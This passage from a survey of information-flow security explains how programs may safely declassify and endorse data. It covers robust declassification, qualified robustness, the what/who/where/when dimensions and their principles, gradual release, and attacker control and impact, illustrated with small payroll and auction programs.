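| Bob's | Bob | Everyone except Bob and the auctioneer | Alice, Bob and the auctioneer | Reject |

The program fails because Alice appears in both lists for Bob's bid. She could end the auction early and read Bob's bid before submitting her own. An analysis that treated Bob as the only attacker would have accepted the program. Both releases pass if the auctioneer alone decides when the auction ends and Bob's entry reflects this.

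A compiler can't check this condition directly, because it would have to prove that someone is not among the people who may have influenced a value. Principals can give others authority to act for them, and the compiler may not know of every such grant. Chong and Myers instead turn the list of people who may have influenced the data, or the pc, into a list of readers. Anyone on this list who may read the data after the release must have been able to read it before. Alice is on the list for `closing` and may read Bob's bid after the release, but she couldn't before, so the check fails.

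Some labels in Jif are not known until the program runs. The compiler treats data with such a label as if anyone may have influenced it, unless the program has already compared the label with a known one.

The auction also needs endorsement. Alice influences her own bid, but Bob has to accept it as trusted for the auction to work. Chong and Myers argue that he can, because the auction's security does not depend on the amount she bids. The function that collects her bid therefore endorses it.

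The condition for endorsement is also stated from each principal's point of view. If, in Bob's view, an endorsement removes Alice from the people who may have influenced a value, Alice must not have influenced the decision to endorse it. For example, she may choose how much to bid, but not whether the program treats her bid as trusted. Chong and Myers proved that programs that pass their rules for declassification and endorsement satisfy qualified robustness against every principal.

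### Why the two operators are not mirror images

In qualified robustness, `endorse` is not the mirror image of `declassify`, although integrity is roughly the mirror image of confidentiality. The definition replaces endorsed values with arbitrary ones but leaves declassified values unchanged, and the type rules protect both operators in the same way, by keeping attackers from deciding whether they run.

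Myers and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that both operators are privileged and dangerous, and robustness is about controlling access to such operators, so the same restrictions should apply to both. The other is that treating integrity as an exact mirror image of confidentiality gives a very weak kind of integrity, and the arbitrary-value treatment of `endorse` compensates for this. They describe the complete relation between declassification and endorsement as "still unsettled" and leave it for future work.

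## 2005–2009: The four dimensions of declassification and the tests for a sound policy

Robust declassification and qualified robustness were two of many proposed conditions for safe release. *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice* lists eighteen named conditions, and it was often unclear how they were related. In *Dimensions and Principles of Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands (2005) sorted the conditions by the aspect of release each one restricts and proposed tests that any such condition should pass. They published a longer version in 2009. According to Mantel and Reinhard, earlier work by Mantel and Sands had already distinguished what a program releases, who controls the release and where it happens. Sabelfeld and Sands separated time from place, adding "when" as a fourth dimension.

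| Dimension | Question | Definitions that address it | Payroll rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Which part of a secret may a program release, or how much of it? | Selective dependency, delimited release, relaxed noninterference, limits on bits | Release only the average |
| Who | Who controls the release? | Ownership labels, robust declassification, qualified robustness | Only the payroll office chooses the group |
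| Where | Which levels may the information pass through, or which lines of code may release it? | Intransitive noninterference, the Mantel–Sands condition, non-disclosure | Release only to the annual report |
| When | After how much computation, how rarely, or after which event may a release happen? | Relative secrecy, approximate noninterference, admissibility, noninterference until | Release only after the accounts close |

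A definition's dimension depends on what it guarantees, which may differ from what the programmer writes. A line such as `published := declassify(total / 3, public)` names an expression (what) and has a place in the program (where). Only the expression matters under delimited release, and neither matters under robust declassification, which accepts any release that an attacker can't affect.

### The credit card log

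The taxonomy's main example of a policy with a gap is the shop that may log at most four digits of a customer's card number for each purchase. One version of the program is:

```
[•]
log := declassify(four_digits(card, start), public)
```

The variable `start`, which is public and untrusted, gives the position of the first digit to log. An attacker who can read the log sets `start` to 1, 5, 9 and 13 in four successive purchases, each of which stays within the four-digit limit. If card numbers were random, the first purchase would leave 10¹² possibilities, the second 10⁸, the third 10⁴ and the fourth only one.

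Delimited release accepts this program because two cards with the same four digits at `start` produce the same log entry. Robust declassification rejects it because an attacker can distinguish two cards that differ only in their last four digits by setting `start` to 13, but not by setting it to 1.

If the shop now makes `start` trusted, the program becomes robust. But a program whose trusted code logs a different four digits each time, or all sixteen at once, is also robust. A rule that only the last four digits may appear in the log would exclude these programs, but it would not restrict who may trigger an entry or prevent the shop from making one before the customer has paid.

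Sabelfeld and Sands compare the problem to defending a computer network, where attackers look for the weakest point, so every part of the perimeter needs protection. Their long-term goal was a framework that combines policies from all four dimensions.

### Disagreements about where a definition belongs

Sabelfeld and Sands classify some definitions differently from the papers that introduced them. Li and Zdancewic claimed that their function labels were closely related to intransitive noninterference, which restricts where information is released. Sabelfeld and Sands argue that the labels mainly describe what a program may release. If two functions count as equal whenever they return the same results, each label just sorts the secrets into groups, as in Cohen's approach. The restricted rewriting rules for the labels also give some control over how quickly a secret can be released, which belongs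 to the "when" dimension.

The dispute over abstract noninterference is harder to settle by looking at the definitions. This framework, by Roberto Giacobazzi and Isabella Mastroeni, starts from a program that leaks and works out how to weaken the security requirement until the program passes. It can do this in two ways:

- It can hide some of the public output. A program that publishes ten times Carla's salary is secure against an observer who sees only the last digit, which is always 0.
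- It can assume that the observer already knows part of the secret. A program that publishes whether her salary is odd is secure against someone who knows this already.

Giacobazzi and Mastroeni called the results of the first method "attacker models", which Mastroeni placed under "who". They called the second "declassification", placed it under "what", and presented it as robust declassification without active attackers. Sabelfeld and Sands object that robust declassification is about active attackers, and that without them every program is trivially robust. The objection is persuasive if "who" means who controls a release, because how much an observer can see affects what they learn but gives them no control. Even so, Mantel and Reinhard remarked in 2007 that abstract noninterference has similarities to robust declassification.

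Sabelfeld and Sands place Dam and Giambiagi's admissibility under the "when" dimension and John Mullins's admissible interference under "where", despite their similar names.

### Why there is no "how" or "why"

Sabelfeld and Sands considered two more question words, but left out "how" because the other dimensions already cover it. Suppose a company permits release only through a particular hash function. If the program must call that function at a marked line, the policy is about "where". If only the function's result matters, the policy is about "what". If the company also cares about how quickly the function reveals the secret, the policy is partly about "when".

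Sabelfeld and Sands left out "why" because they think the reasons for releasing information depend on the application and belong to software design. For example, a company might publish its average salary because of a law or a union agreement, and it decides this before anyone writes the program.

Sabelfeld and Sands considered the "what" and "when" dimensions fairly easy to define formally for a given model, but they could say little in general about "who" and "where" except that "what" and "when" can't capture them. "What" concerns only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs. "When" also requires a model of time, either as a number of steps or as a sequence of events.

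Some of this difficulty has lasted. In *Compositional Security Definitions for Higher-Order Where Declassification*, Menz, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) state that no compositional definition of "where" declassification existed for higher-order programs, which pass functions around as values. A compositional definition lets a reviewer check the parts of a program separately and conclude that the whole is secure. The paper models higher-order programs using logical relations, which define when two programs are related by following the structure of their types.

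### Checking each dimension in practice

A dimension that is easy to define may still be hard to enforce. Sabelfeld and Sands consider "where" the most natural to check, because a `declassify` in the code shows both the line and the destination level. "What" is harder to check, because an expression inside `declassify` may have changed value by the time the program reaches it.

The "when" dimension can be especially hard to check. The checker must prove that a condition holds whenever the program reaches the release, and that the condition reveals nothing secret. Suppose the payroll program sets `closed` to true early if Carla earns more than 60. The release then follows the rule about closed accounts, but its timing reveals something about Carla's salary.

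In the mid-2000s the Jif compiler checked only "who", through ownership labels. Askarov and Sabelfeld used Jif to implement a protocol for playing poker over a network without a trusted dealer. The program had about 4,500 lines, and *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice* calls it the largest written in a language with security types up to that time. It released information at fourteen points, which Askarov and Sabelfeld described by what, who and where:

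| What the program releases | Who | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Public key for signatures | Anyone | Initialization |
| Public security parameter | Player | Initialization |
| Signature on a message | Player | Sending a message |
| Protocol initialization data (four points) | Player | Initialization |
| Encrypted, shuffled card (three points) | Player | Drawing a card |
| Whether decryption succeeded | Player | Drawing a card |
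| Player's secret encryption key (two points) | Player | Verification |
| Player's secret shuffle | Player | Verification |

The table has no column for "when", but most of the places it lists are stages of the game. Timing matters most for the secret keys, which players reveal so that others can verify the game. A player who released a key while people were still drawing cards could expose cards that should be hidden.

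### The same questions about endorsement

Declassification relaxes a confidentiality label, and endorsement relaxes an integrity label, so Sabelfeld and Sands suggested asking the same four questions about both.

For endorsement, "what" concerns which parts of an untrusted value a program may start to trust. For example, the payroll office might accept the amount in Bob's salary correction but not the name of the person who approved it. "Where" also carries over easily. A company can require corrections to pass through a clerk, or allow endorsement only at marked lines of code.

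The "when" dimension carries over to integrity only in part. It makes sense to trust a message after verifying its digital signature. A rule that untrusted data stays untrusted during any polynomial-time computation is easy to state, but Sabelfeld and Sands saw no obvious use for it.

For "who", they suggested robust endorsement, which would prevent untrusted data from influencing the decision to endorse. Like Myers and colleagues, they thought it might make sense to restrict declassification and endorsement in the same way because both are privileged.

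### Semantic consistency

Sabelfeld and Sands also proposed principles for testing a definition of safe release. The first, semantic consistency, requires that replacing part of a program with one that behaves the same not change whether the program is secure, provided that neither part contains declassification. A programmer could then rewrite the loop that adds up the salaries without having to reconsider the whole program's security.

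Admissibility violates this principle because it depends on how a program computes its output. If the protocol's function f returns its input unchanged, `published := f(salary_carla)` is admissible but `published := salary_carla` is not. Relaxed noninterference violates it for a similar reason, since it treats two expressions as equal only if its rewriting rules connect them.

Other definitions pass only if we assume an unusually powerful observer. Sabelfeld and Sands call this a semantic anomaly. To find one, they treat all data as public and ask which programs the definition can still tell apart. Under robust declassification, an observer notices every assignment to a public variable, even one that leaves the value unchanged. Consider a program in which a visitor controls `box`:

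```
[•]
if box then
    if salary_carla > 60 then published := published
```

Deleting the inner assignment makes the program robust, even though the assignment does nothing and most people would expect its removal to make no difference. The definition treats the assignment as a visible event that reveals something about Carla's salary, and the visitor decides whether this event can happen.

The Mantel–Sands condition has a different anomaly, because its observer can distinguish programs that run at different speeds. This is useful if an attacker controls how a computer divides its time between threads (parts of a program that run side by side). Non-disclosure goes further and in effect lets the attacker change a program's local variables, so it rejects a program that sets a local variable to false and then leaks a secret only if the variable is true. Overestimating the attacker is safe,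 but it rules out harmless programs.

Policies based on computing time need a narrower version of the principle. Even if a program can't leak a password in polynomial time, an equivalent but much faster program might, so the replacement must preserve running time as well as results.

### Conservativity

Conservativity requires that a program without declassification be secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference. Chong and Myers's noninterference until breaks this rule, as a one-line program shows:

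```
if salary_carla > salary_carla then published := 0
```

No number is greater than itself, so the assignment never runs and the program satisfies noninterference. However, Chong and Myers defined their condition only for programs that pass their type checker, and the checker rejects this one because it assigns to a public variable inside a branch on a secret.

The same line breaks semantic consistency, because the checker rejects it but accepts a program that does nothing, and the two behave the same way. Sabelfeld and Sands argue that every definition restricted to programs that pass an automatic check has this problem. To treat all equivalent programs alike, the check would have to recognize every branch that can never run, and no algorithm can do this.

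They therefore examined a version of the condition without the type checker, which they call typeless noninterference until. It passes both tests, apart from an anomaly in how it compares functions, but it fails the tests below.

### Monotonicity of release

A `declassify` marks an exception to a rule, so adding one should never make a secure program insecure. This is monotonicity of release. The Mantel–Sands condition, which marks a release with square brackets, breaks it:

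```
if salary_carla = 70 then [report := report] else report := report
```

Without the brackets, both branches do the same thing and the program is secure. With the brackets, the definition assumes that readers of the report can see a release happen, even though the release contains nothing new, so they would learn whether Carla earns 70. Sabelfeld and Sands propose an easy fix, which is to treat a release that reveals nothing as an ordinary step.

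Typeless noninterference until fails because its conditions can refer to other releases. A one-time pad is a random key used to encrypt a single message, and anyone who has both the pad and the encrypted message can read the original. A sensible policy would let a program release either one if it has not released the other. If a program releases the pad and also contains a `declassify` for the encrypted message that reveals nothing about it, the definition rejects the program, but would accept it without that `declassify`.

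### Non-occlusion and trailing attacks

Non-occlusion says that a declassification must not hide some other leak. To show why the first three principles are not enough, Sabelfeld and Sands describe a deliberately bad policy, naive release. Under this policy, a program is secure if any two runs with the same public inputs either look the same to the public or include at least one run that executes a `declassify`. It satisfies the other three principles, but it accepts this program:

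```
published := declassify(0, public)
published := salary_carla
```

The first line reveals nothing and excuses the second.

Delimited release has a milder form of the problem, because a `declassify` in a branch that never runs can permit an ordinary assignment to release the same average.

Qualified robustness fails because it treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything. This can make the definition consider releases that never happen, as in the following program:

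```
[•]
form := 0
pick := endorse(form, trusted)
if pick = 1 then published := declassify(salary_carla, public)
if box then published := declassify(salary_carla, public)
```

In every real run `pick` is 0, so the fourth line releases nothing, and a visitor who controls `box` decides whether the company publishes Carla's salary. But the definition also covers possible runs in which `pick` is 1, and those reveal her salary whatever the visitor does. The definition therefore never requires runs with different salaries to look alike, so it doesn't rule out the visitor's control over the last line. The type rules do reject the program, because the test on `box` makes the pc untrusted. Sabelfeld and Sands note that the arbitrary-value treatment makes sense if attack code can run immediately before each endorsement, since the attacker could then choose any value, but here the second line prevents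 that.

The trailing-attack test is a special case of non-occlusion. Take a secure program that finishes, and append an insecure one that uses new variables. The combined program should be insecure. Typeless noninterference until fails this test:

```
result := declassify(guess = password, public)
published := salary_carla
```

The condition covers only the part of each run before the last release that the policy declares, so it misses any leak after the password check. The original version avoids the problem because its type checker rejects the second line. Sabelfeld and Sands suggest adding a special label for the end of the program and requiring released data to reach it last, so that the condition covers the whole run.

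### Which definitions pass

Sabelfeld and Sands summarize their results for the four principles in a table that they call partial. An asterisk marks a pass that depends on a semantic anomaly. In the table, "partial release" means policies such as Cohen's that sort secrets into groups. Monotonicity doesn't apply to these policies because they have no `declassify` to add.

| Definition | Dimension | Semantic consistency | Conservativity | Monotonicity | Non-occlusion |
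|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial release | What | Pass | Pass | Not applicable | Pass |
| Delimited release | What | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Relaxed noninterference | What | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Naive release | What | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Robust declassification | Who | Pass* | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Qualified robustness | Who | Pass* | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Intransitive noninterference (Mantel–Sands) | Where | Pass* | Pass | Fail | Pass |
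| Admissibility | When | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Noninterference until | When | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Typeless noninterference until | When | Pass* | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Sabelfeld and Sands give most of these results without proof, and at least one needs a qualification. The table lists robust declassification as satisfying conservativity, but its definition requires only that an attacker cannot affect what is released, whether or not the program uses `declassify`. Taken literally, it accepts the line `published := salary_carla` in trusted code, which contains no declassification and violates noninterference. The result holds if we add a rule that programs without declassification must satisfy noninterference, and they mention that any definition can meet the principle by adding such a rule.

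Robust declassification also passes the other tests partly because it is a weak requirement. It treats every release that attackers can't affect as intended, so no such release has to be hidden behind another. A definition can therefore do well in the table without protecting much.

Sabelfeld and Sands don't think every policy has to satisfy every principle. They treat a failure as a sign of a possible weakness that someone should explain. Admissibility fails semantic consistency because Dam and Giambiagi chose to base it on the text of a protocol. Someone implementing that protocol may want an unencrypted message rejected even if the encryption function happens to leave it unchanged. Typeless "noninterference until" fails on trailing attacks, which is harder to excuse because a password check shouldn't permit the publication of a salary.

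The tests also exposed problems in work by Sabelfeld and Sands themselves. Sabelfeld had helped design delimited release and qualified robustness, and Sands had helped design the Mantel–Sands condition.

### Combining what and where

Mantel and Reinhard turned the principles into theorems about their own security conditions, one for the where dimension and two, WHAT₁ and WHAT₂, for the what dimension. They proved semantic consistency and conservativity for all three, but found that non-occlusion can't be proved for a new definition of security. The proof would need an independent definition of a leak, which their conditions were meant to supply.

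They also found a conflict between monotonicity and the ability to check a program in parts. Suppose a company allows the release of the sum of Bob's and Carla's salaries, and a program reads:

```
salary_bob := 0
[published := salary_bob + salary_carla]
```

If Bob earns 50 and Carla 70, the permitted sum is 120, but the program publishes 70, which is Carla's salary. Neither line is a problem alone, because the first publishes nothing and the second publishes exactly the permitted sum.

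A definition that accepts each line separately can't be compositional, because it must reject the two together. The alternative is to reject the first line whenever the policy permits the sum. But the first line is secure under a policy that permits no releases, so permitting the sum would make a secure program insecure, which violates monotonicity. WHAT₁ is compositional but not monotone, while WHAT₂ is monotone but not compositional. Mantel and Reinhard consider neither better.

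The type checker enforces the *where* and *what* dimensions together, and any program that passes it satisfies all three conditions. To avoid the leak above, it forbids assignments to any variable that appears in a larger escape-hatch expression, such as a sum.

Mantel and Reinhard tried the checker on an email filter. The "where" policy lets mail from the network reach the reader only through the filter. The "what" policy lets the public learn whether a message contains malware, for use in statistics, but not the message itself. The example program passes the check and forwards only clean messages. But Mantel and Reinhard point out that their policy doesn't require messages to be clean, so a filter that delivered infected mail could also comply. They say a more detailed policy could add this requirement.

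Their work deals with two dimensions and leaves out the attacker's influence on a release. In 2005, Boniface Hicks and colleagues had combined the "where" and "who" dimensions for programs that use encryption. Their condition requires noninterference except for differences that come from trusted encryption functions.

### Policies that change while a program runs

Ten years after the taxonomy, Sands helped to revise it in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (Broberg, van Delft and Sands, 2015), which argues that the four dimensions differ too much in nature to form a single list. "Where" and "when" often coincide, while level locality and code locality, both called "where", have little in common.

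They study policies that change during a run, such as one that lets a company publish its average once it has closed its accounts. They divide such a policy into three levels of control and examine the dimensions separately at each level.

| Level of control | Payroll example | Dimensions that apply |
|---|---|---|
| The flows that could ever be allowed | Payroll data never flows to the public, or only the average does | What, and where in the sense of levels |
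| The rule that selects which flows are allowed now | The average may flow once `closed` is true | Who, where and when |
| The rule that limits changes to the selection | Only the accounts department may set `closed` | Who, where and when |

This division helps explain the flaw in the payroll program, which satisfied separate policies on content, place and time even though any visitor to the website could set `closed`. The company had the second level of control, because it had decided when the average could be released, but it lacked the third, because it had not limited who could affect that timing.

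Broberg and colleagues place robustness at the third level, mainly under *who*, and say it partly addresses *what* because it limits which data a program may declassify. Sabelfeld and Sands had insisted that robust declassification doesn't concern *what*. The two views are compatible if the first is about Jif's type rules, which let a program declassify only trusted data, and the second is about the definition of robustness, which allows the release of any secret that attackers can't affect.

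Broberg and colleagues also criticize Sabelfeld and Sands's taxonomy for using "declassification" for nearly every way of relaxing noninterference, including policies that never change. They want to reserve the word for data, such as a salary, because a policy can be changed but not declassified. They also distinguish two meanings of the word. Relabelling changes the status of the information itself, as when an army declassifies a document. Copying release, which Jif's operator performs, creates a public copy and leaves the original secret.

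Relabelling and copying release differ if the payroll program publishes the average, deletes it from the web page and later publishes it again. Under relabelling, the average is already public and needs no new permission. Under copying release, only the deleted copy was public, so the program has to declassify the average a second time.

Questions like this one, which Broberg and colleagues call facets, distinguish between definitions that the four dimensions group together. In another of their salary examples, Bob and Carla both allow a report to include their average salary, which is 60. Carla then withdraws her permission, and the program adds Bob's salary, 50, to the report. Readers can work out that Carla earns 70. Bob's permission covers the second release, but the release goes against Carla's current wishes. All nine definitions in their comparison would allow the release, because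 they accept a flow if any part of the policy permits it.

A definition can also get a facet wrong by accident. Nikhil Swamy and colleagues designed the language Rx partly to stop information from moving in two steps when the policy never allowed the direct route. In their example, a patient's records flow to a hospital during treatment, and a doctor who joins after the patient has left should not see them. Broberg and colleagues show that Rx's security condition still accepts such flows. They recommend deciding how to treat each facet before writing a definition.

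Later work has also grouped the problems differently. *Expressing Information Flow Properties* (Kozyri, Chong and Myers, 2022) organizes four decades of definitions by the attacker, the model of computation and the conditions under which information may flow. Its chapter on "reclassification", a broader term than declassification, treats conditions for release separately from robustness. Limits on how much a program may reveal have their own chapter, whereas Sabelfeld and Sands placed them under the "what" dimension. Kozyri and Schneider apply the broader view to labels. In their system, the sequence of operations that produced a value determines its restrictions, so an operation such as encryption or averaging can change who may read the result, who may have influenced it, or both.

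## 2007–2011: Measuring what an attacker knows and can control

Most of the definitions in the taxonomy are based on whether an observer could tell apart two complete runs of a program started with different secrets. This comparison detects a leak but doesn't show which output caused it, and it works badly for programs that never finish. From 2007, researchers developed definitions that track, after each output of a single run, which secrets could still have produced everything the observer has seen.

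### The secrets that remain possible

*Gradual Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) defines the attacker's knowledge as the set of secret inputs consistent with what the attacker has observed. If a program publishes the sum of Bob's and Carla's salaries and the attacker sees 120, the set contains every pair of salaries that adds up to 120, such as 50 and 70 or 60 and 60. The name can be confusing because a larger set means the attacker knows less.

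For a program C, a starting state s and public outputs o₁, …, oₙ, the knowledge k(C, s, o₁…oₙ) is the set of all starting states that have the same public values as s and from which C can produce o₁…oₙ. Every assignment to a public variable and the end of the program count as outputs. A new output can only rule out starting states, so the set never grows.

Noninterference now requires that the set never shrink. Gradual release, the condition that Askarov and Sabelfeld propose, lets it shrink only when the program executes a `declassify`. Suppose the company sorts salaries into four bands, numbered 0 to 3, and Carla's secret band is 2. The payroll program reads:

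```
published := 0
high := declassify(band >= 2, public)
copy := high
odd := band mod 2
```

| Line | Output | Bands still possible | Gradual release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program starts | None | 0, 1, 2, 3 | |
| `published := 0` | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Accept |
| `high := declassify(band >= 2, public)` | true | 2, 3 | Accept, since this is a release |
| `copy := high` | true | 2, 3 | Accept |
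| `odd := band mod 2` | 0 | 2 | Reject |

The last line removes band 3 from the set without a `declassify`, so the program violates gradual release. It would satisfy the condition if the last line were also a `declassify`.

Mantel and Sands reject the program that publishes the average twice and marks only the first line as a release. The program satisfies gradual release, however, because the second line reveals nothing new.

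Gradual release is stricter than delimited release about where a leak occurs, as this program shows:

```
spare := salary_bob
salary_bob := 0
first := declassify(salary_bob, public)
salary_bob := spare
second := salary_bob
```

The `declassify` publishes 0 regardless of Bob's salary, and the last line publishes his real salary. Delimited release accepts the program because the escape hatch `salary_bob` refers to the salary's starting value, which the program may then release anywhere. Gradual release rejects it because the set of salaries the attacker considers possible shrinks at an ordinary assignment.

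The only restriction the type rules add to the usual label checks is that a `declassify` may not appear inside a branch or loop that depends on a secret. Suppose a program declassifies Bob's salary only if Carla earns more than 60. If it ends without publishing anything, the observer learns that Carla earns 60 or less, even though no `declassify` has run. Askarov and Sabelfeld proved that every program that passes their rules satisfies gradual release.

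They also extended the condition to encryption. They treat declassifying a value as encrypting it with a fresh key, publishing the result and immediately releasing the key. A program can also release the key later, as when a distributor sends out a large encrypted film and releases the key on the day of the premiere.

Gradual release puts no limit on what a `declassify` reveals, so `published := declassify(salary_carla, public)` satisfies it. Askarov and Sabelfeld classify gradual release mainly as a "where" policy. They suggest adding a "what" policy by listing the expressions that each release may reveal, but they don't work out the details.

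### Release policies written as assertions

Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement* (2008), worked out a combination of this kind. They write policies with program assertions, which are statements about a program's variables that must be true when execution reaches a certain point. Programmers already use assertions to check that programs are correct, and tools exist to prove them. A policy, which they call a flowspec, has the form

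flow pre P & A(e) mod x.

P is an ordinary assertion that must hold when the release happens. A(e), called an agreement, means that the two runs under comparison have the same value for the expression e, which in effect permits the release of e. A policy can contain several agreements. The public variable x is the only one that the release may change. The payroll company could write

flow pre closed & A(total / 3) mod published,

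which lets the program publish the average once `closed` is true.

Their main example is a clinic whose bookkeeper sends a patient's diagnosis to an insurance representative. The policy covers four questions:

- **What:** the agreement names the diagnosis and leaves out the doctor's notes.
- **When:** the record must be the latest version, a doctor must have committed to the diagnosis, and the audit log must already contain an entry for this release.
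- **Under whose authority:** both the bookkeeper and the representative must have valid credentials for their roles.
- **Where:** only assignments that the programmer has marked as releases may use the policy.

Checking a program takes three steps. First, a type checker applies the usual label rules to everything except the marked releases, and rejects any release inside a branch on a secret. Second, a program verifier proves that P holds on every path to the release. In the clinic's program, the release sits inside an `if` that tests whether the record is committed, and the log entry is written earlier in the same branch. The credentials are a condition for calling the procedure, so the verifier must check them at every call. The specification of the database lookup must guarantee that it returns the latest version.

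The third step proves that the release reveals only what the agreements permit. The verifier shows that if two runs agree on the diagnosis, they put the same value in the insurer's record. Only this step uses a logic for pairs of runs, and it covers one assignment at a time.

Banerjee and colleagues proved that programs that pass all three steps satisfy conditioned gradual release. As before, ordinary program steps may not shrink the set of possible secrets. When a release happens, P must hold, and the set must stay at least as large as if someone had told the observer the values of the permitted expressions. Suppose Carla is in band 2 and a policy permits only the answer to "is Carla's band at least 2?" A line that declassifies the band itself fails because it reduces the set to band 2, while the policy requires both bands 2 and 3 to remain possible.

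They also corrected how gradual release handles programs that don't finish. Askarov and Sabelfeld's starting set contains only the secrets for which the program ends. Consider this program:

```
published := 1
if salary_carla > 60 then published := 0
else while true do skip
```

An observer who sees 1 change to 0 learns that Carla earns more than 60. Gradual release accepts the program because it considers only runs that finish, so its set of possible salaries never included those of 60 or less. Banerjee and colleagues object that someone who sees the outputs as they appear can't rule out an endless run in advance. Their definition includes unfinished runs and therefore rejects the program. Their type checker forbids all loops that depend on secrets.

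In Banerjee and colleagues' policies, an agreement refers to the value of an expression at the time of release. A program could therefore copy Carla's salary into `salary_bob` and release it under a policy for Bob's salary, a weakness that delimited release avoids. The checker prevents this by forbidding assignments to any secret variable that a policy mentions. Banerjee and colleagues admit that this is impractical, since an electronic wallet has to reduce its balance after every purchase. They suggest letting policies refer to the balance at the start of a session, but leave this for later work.

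The attacker in their model can read the program but can't change anything. If visitors to the website can set `closed`, the assertion in the payroll policy still holds at the moment of release, so the program passes in March.

### A server that satisfies the old definition

Askarov and Myers, in *A Semantic Framework for Declassification and Endorsement* (2010), brought active attackers into this approach, and expanded the work in 2011. One of their objections to the earlier definition of robustness concerned programs that never terminate. This small payroll server answers requests indefinitely:

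```
while true do
    [•]
    published := declassify(average(group), public)
```

On each pass through the loop, a visitor's code fills the hole and can change `group`, which is public and untrusted. By asking for Alice, then Bob, then Carla, the visitor gets 30, 50 and 70. The program still satisfies the 2004 definition of robust declassification, because that definition constrains a pair of starting states only if some attack makes both runs finish and look the same, and no run of this server finishes.

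The 2004 type rules reject the server because `group` is untrusted, so the flaw is in the definition. But the theorem behind those rules guaranteed only that accepted programs satisfy the definition, and every program that never terminates satisfies it anyway. Passing the type check therefore proved nothing about a server's robustness.

Askarov and Myers also objected that earlier work had mostly ignored endorsement. Qualified robustness did cover endorsement, but it did so by considering runs that may never happen.

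### Attacker control

Their alternative uses two sets of attacks. For a run with a fixed starting state and a chosen attack, *attacker control* after each output is the set of attacks that could have led to the same releases so far. A release is any output that shrinks the attacker's knowledge set. Just as a larger knowledge set means the attacker knows less, a larger control set means the attacker has less influence, because more attacks produce the same releases.

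*Release control* is the part of this set that leads somewhere. It contains the attacks after which the program will release something more, or will finish. A program is robust if, at every release,

release control just before ⊆ attacker control just after.

Every attack that could have led to a further release, or to the end of the program, must lead to this same release.

In the payroll server, suppose Alice earns 30, Bob 50 and Carla 70, and the chosen attack asks for Bob alone. Before the first output, nothing has been released, so attacker control still includes all attacks. Release control includes all seven groups a visitor can choose, because the program will publish a figure for each. The server then publishes 50. Only three choices give 50: Bob alone, Alice with Carla, and all three employees. The other four give 30, 40, 60 and 70, so they drop out of attacker control. Attacker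 control now includes only three of the seven choices in release control, so the definition rejects the server without needing any run to finish.

The three remaining choices all print 50 but reveal different things about the salaries. The definition compares outputs from this starting state and from every other one. If Bob earned 60, the same three choices would print 60, 50 and 53.3.

If the server always averages all three employees, whatever the visitor does, then every attack that reaches an output leads to 50, so the two sets match. On the second pass the server publishes 50 again, which isn't a release because it reveals nothing new.

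### Stalling a program

A visitor could fill the hole with an endless loop so that the average never appears. Askarov and Myers call this a pure availability attack. The attacker learns nothing from it, and their definition of release control allows it because the program neither releases anything nor finishes. A program still violates release control if an attacker can make it finish without the release, as when it publishes the average only if a visitor ticks a box.

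Sometimes stalling does reveal a secret:

```
[•]
while limit > salary_carla do skip
published := 1
```

If a visitor sets `limit` to 60 and the program publishes 1, Carla earns at least 60. If it hangs instead, she earns less. Askarov and Myers therefore define two versions of robustness. Under the *progress-sensitive* version, the attacker can tell when a program has stopped making progress, so this program is not robust. The *progress-insensitive* version doesn't count anything the attacker learns merely from the program reaching its next output, so under it the program is robust.

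The new definitions also depend on the order of releases:

```
[•]
answer := declassify(salary_carla > limit, public)
published := declassify(salary_carla, public)
```

The 2004 definition accepts this program because it releases the salary under every attack. Askarov and Myers reject it because the visitor's `limit` affects the first release. They accept it if the two assignments are swapped, since the answer then reveals nothing to an attacker who already knows the salary. The attacker ends up with the same knowledge in both cases, but rejecting the original order makes sense if the attacker can act on the answer before the salary appears. Askarov and Myers regard their condition as covering part of the "where" dimension as well as "who".

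### Endorsement without imaginary runs

Qualified robustness lets `endorse` return any value. Askarov and Myers let it return the real value, and record that value in the run. When they compare release control with attacker control, they leave out the attacks that would have led to a different value at one of the recorded endorsements. They call these attacks irrelevant, because the programmer has already accepted the attacker's influence over that value. The condition becomes

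release control just before, minus irrelevant attacks ⊆ attacker control just after.

Suppose the payroll program endorses a visitor's choice of group and then publishes the average. In a run where the visitor chooses Bob, every attack that chooses another group is irrelevant. The remaining attacks all result in the output 50, so the program passes. The endorsement is as permissive as it was under qualified robustness.

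The program that Sabelfeld and Sands used against qualified robustness shows the difference. It endorses a value that is always 0, and under qualified robustness that endorsement hid a visitor's control over whether Carla's salary was released. Under the newer definition, the recorded value is 0 in every run, so no attack is irrelevant. The program fails because it releases the salary only if the visitor ticks the box.

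An endorsement also applies only to the value endorsed. If a program endorses the answer to "does Carla earn more than `limit`?", a later comparison of `limit` with Bob's salary still violates the condition, because visitors who choose different limits can get the same answer about Carla but different answers about Bob. If the program endorses `limit` itself, both comparisons satisfy the condition.

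The service with an embargo on new data can test a requester's stated time with a checked endorsement, which combines the test and the endorsement in one step:

```
[•]
endorse(req_time) if req_time <= now then
    if req_time >= embargo then published := declassify(new_data, public)
    else published := old_data
else published := old_data
```

The program treats `req_time` as trusted only if the check succeeds. Suppose the embargo ends at noon. At 11:00, a requester who claims that it is 13:00 fails the check, and one who claims 10:30 passes but still gets the old data. The check works only if `now` is already trusted. Comparing two values from the same requester gives no protection, because the requester can choose both to make the check succeed. Askarov and Myers show that, for programs that pass their type rules, a checked endorsement is equivalent to endorsing the result of the check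 and then, if the check succeeds, endorsing the value.

### Attacker impact

Attackers can also do harm without learning a secret, by changing trusted data. *Attacker impact* measures this as the set of attacks that would have caused the same sequence of changes to trusted variables so far. A smaller set means that the attacker has more influence. This definition parallels that of attacker knowledge, which is the set of secrets consistent with the public outputs.

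Askarov and Myers use it to define robustness for integrity. Apart from irrelevant attacks, every attack that leads to another change in trusted data, or to the end of the program, must lead to the same one. Suppose Bob's salary correction arrives through the online form:

```
[•]
salary_bob := form_bob
```

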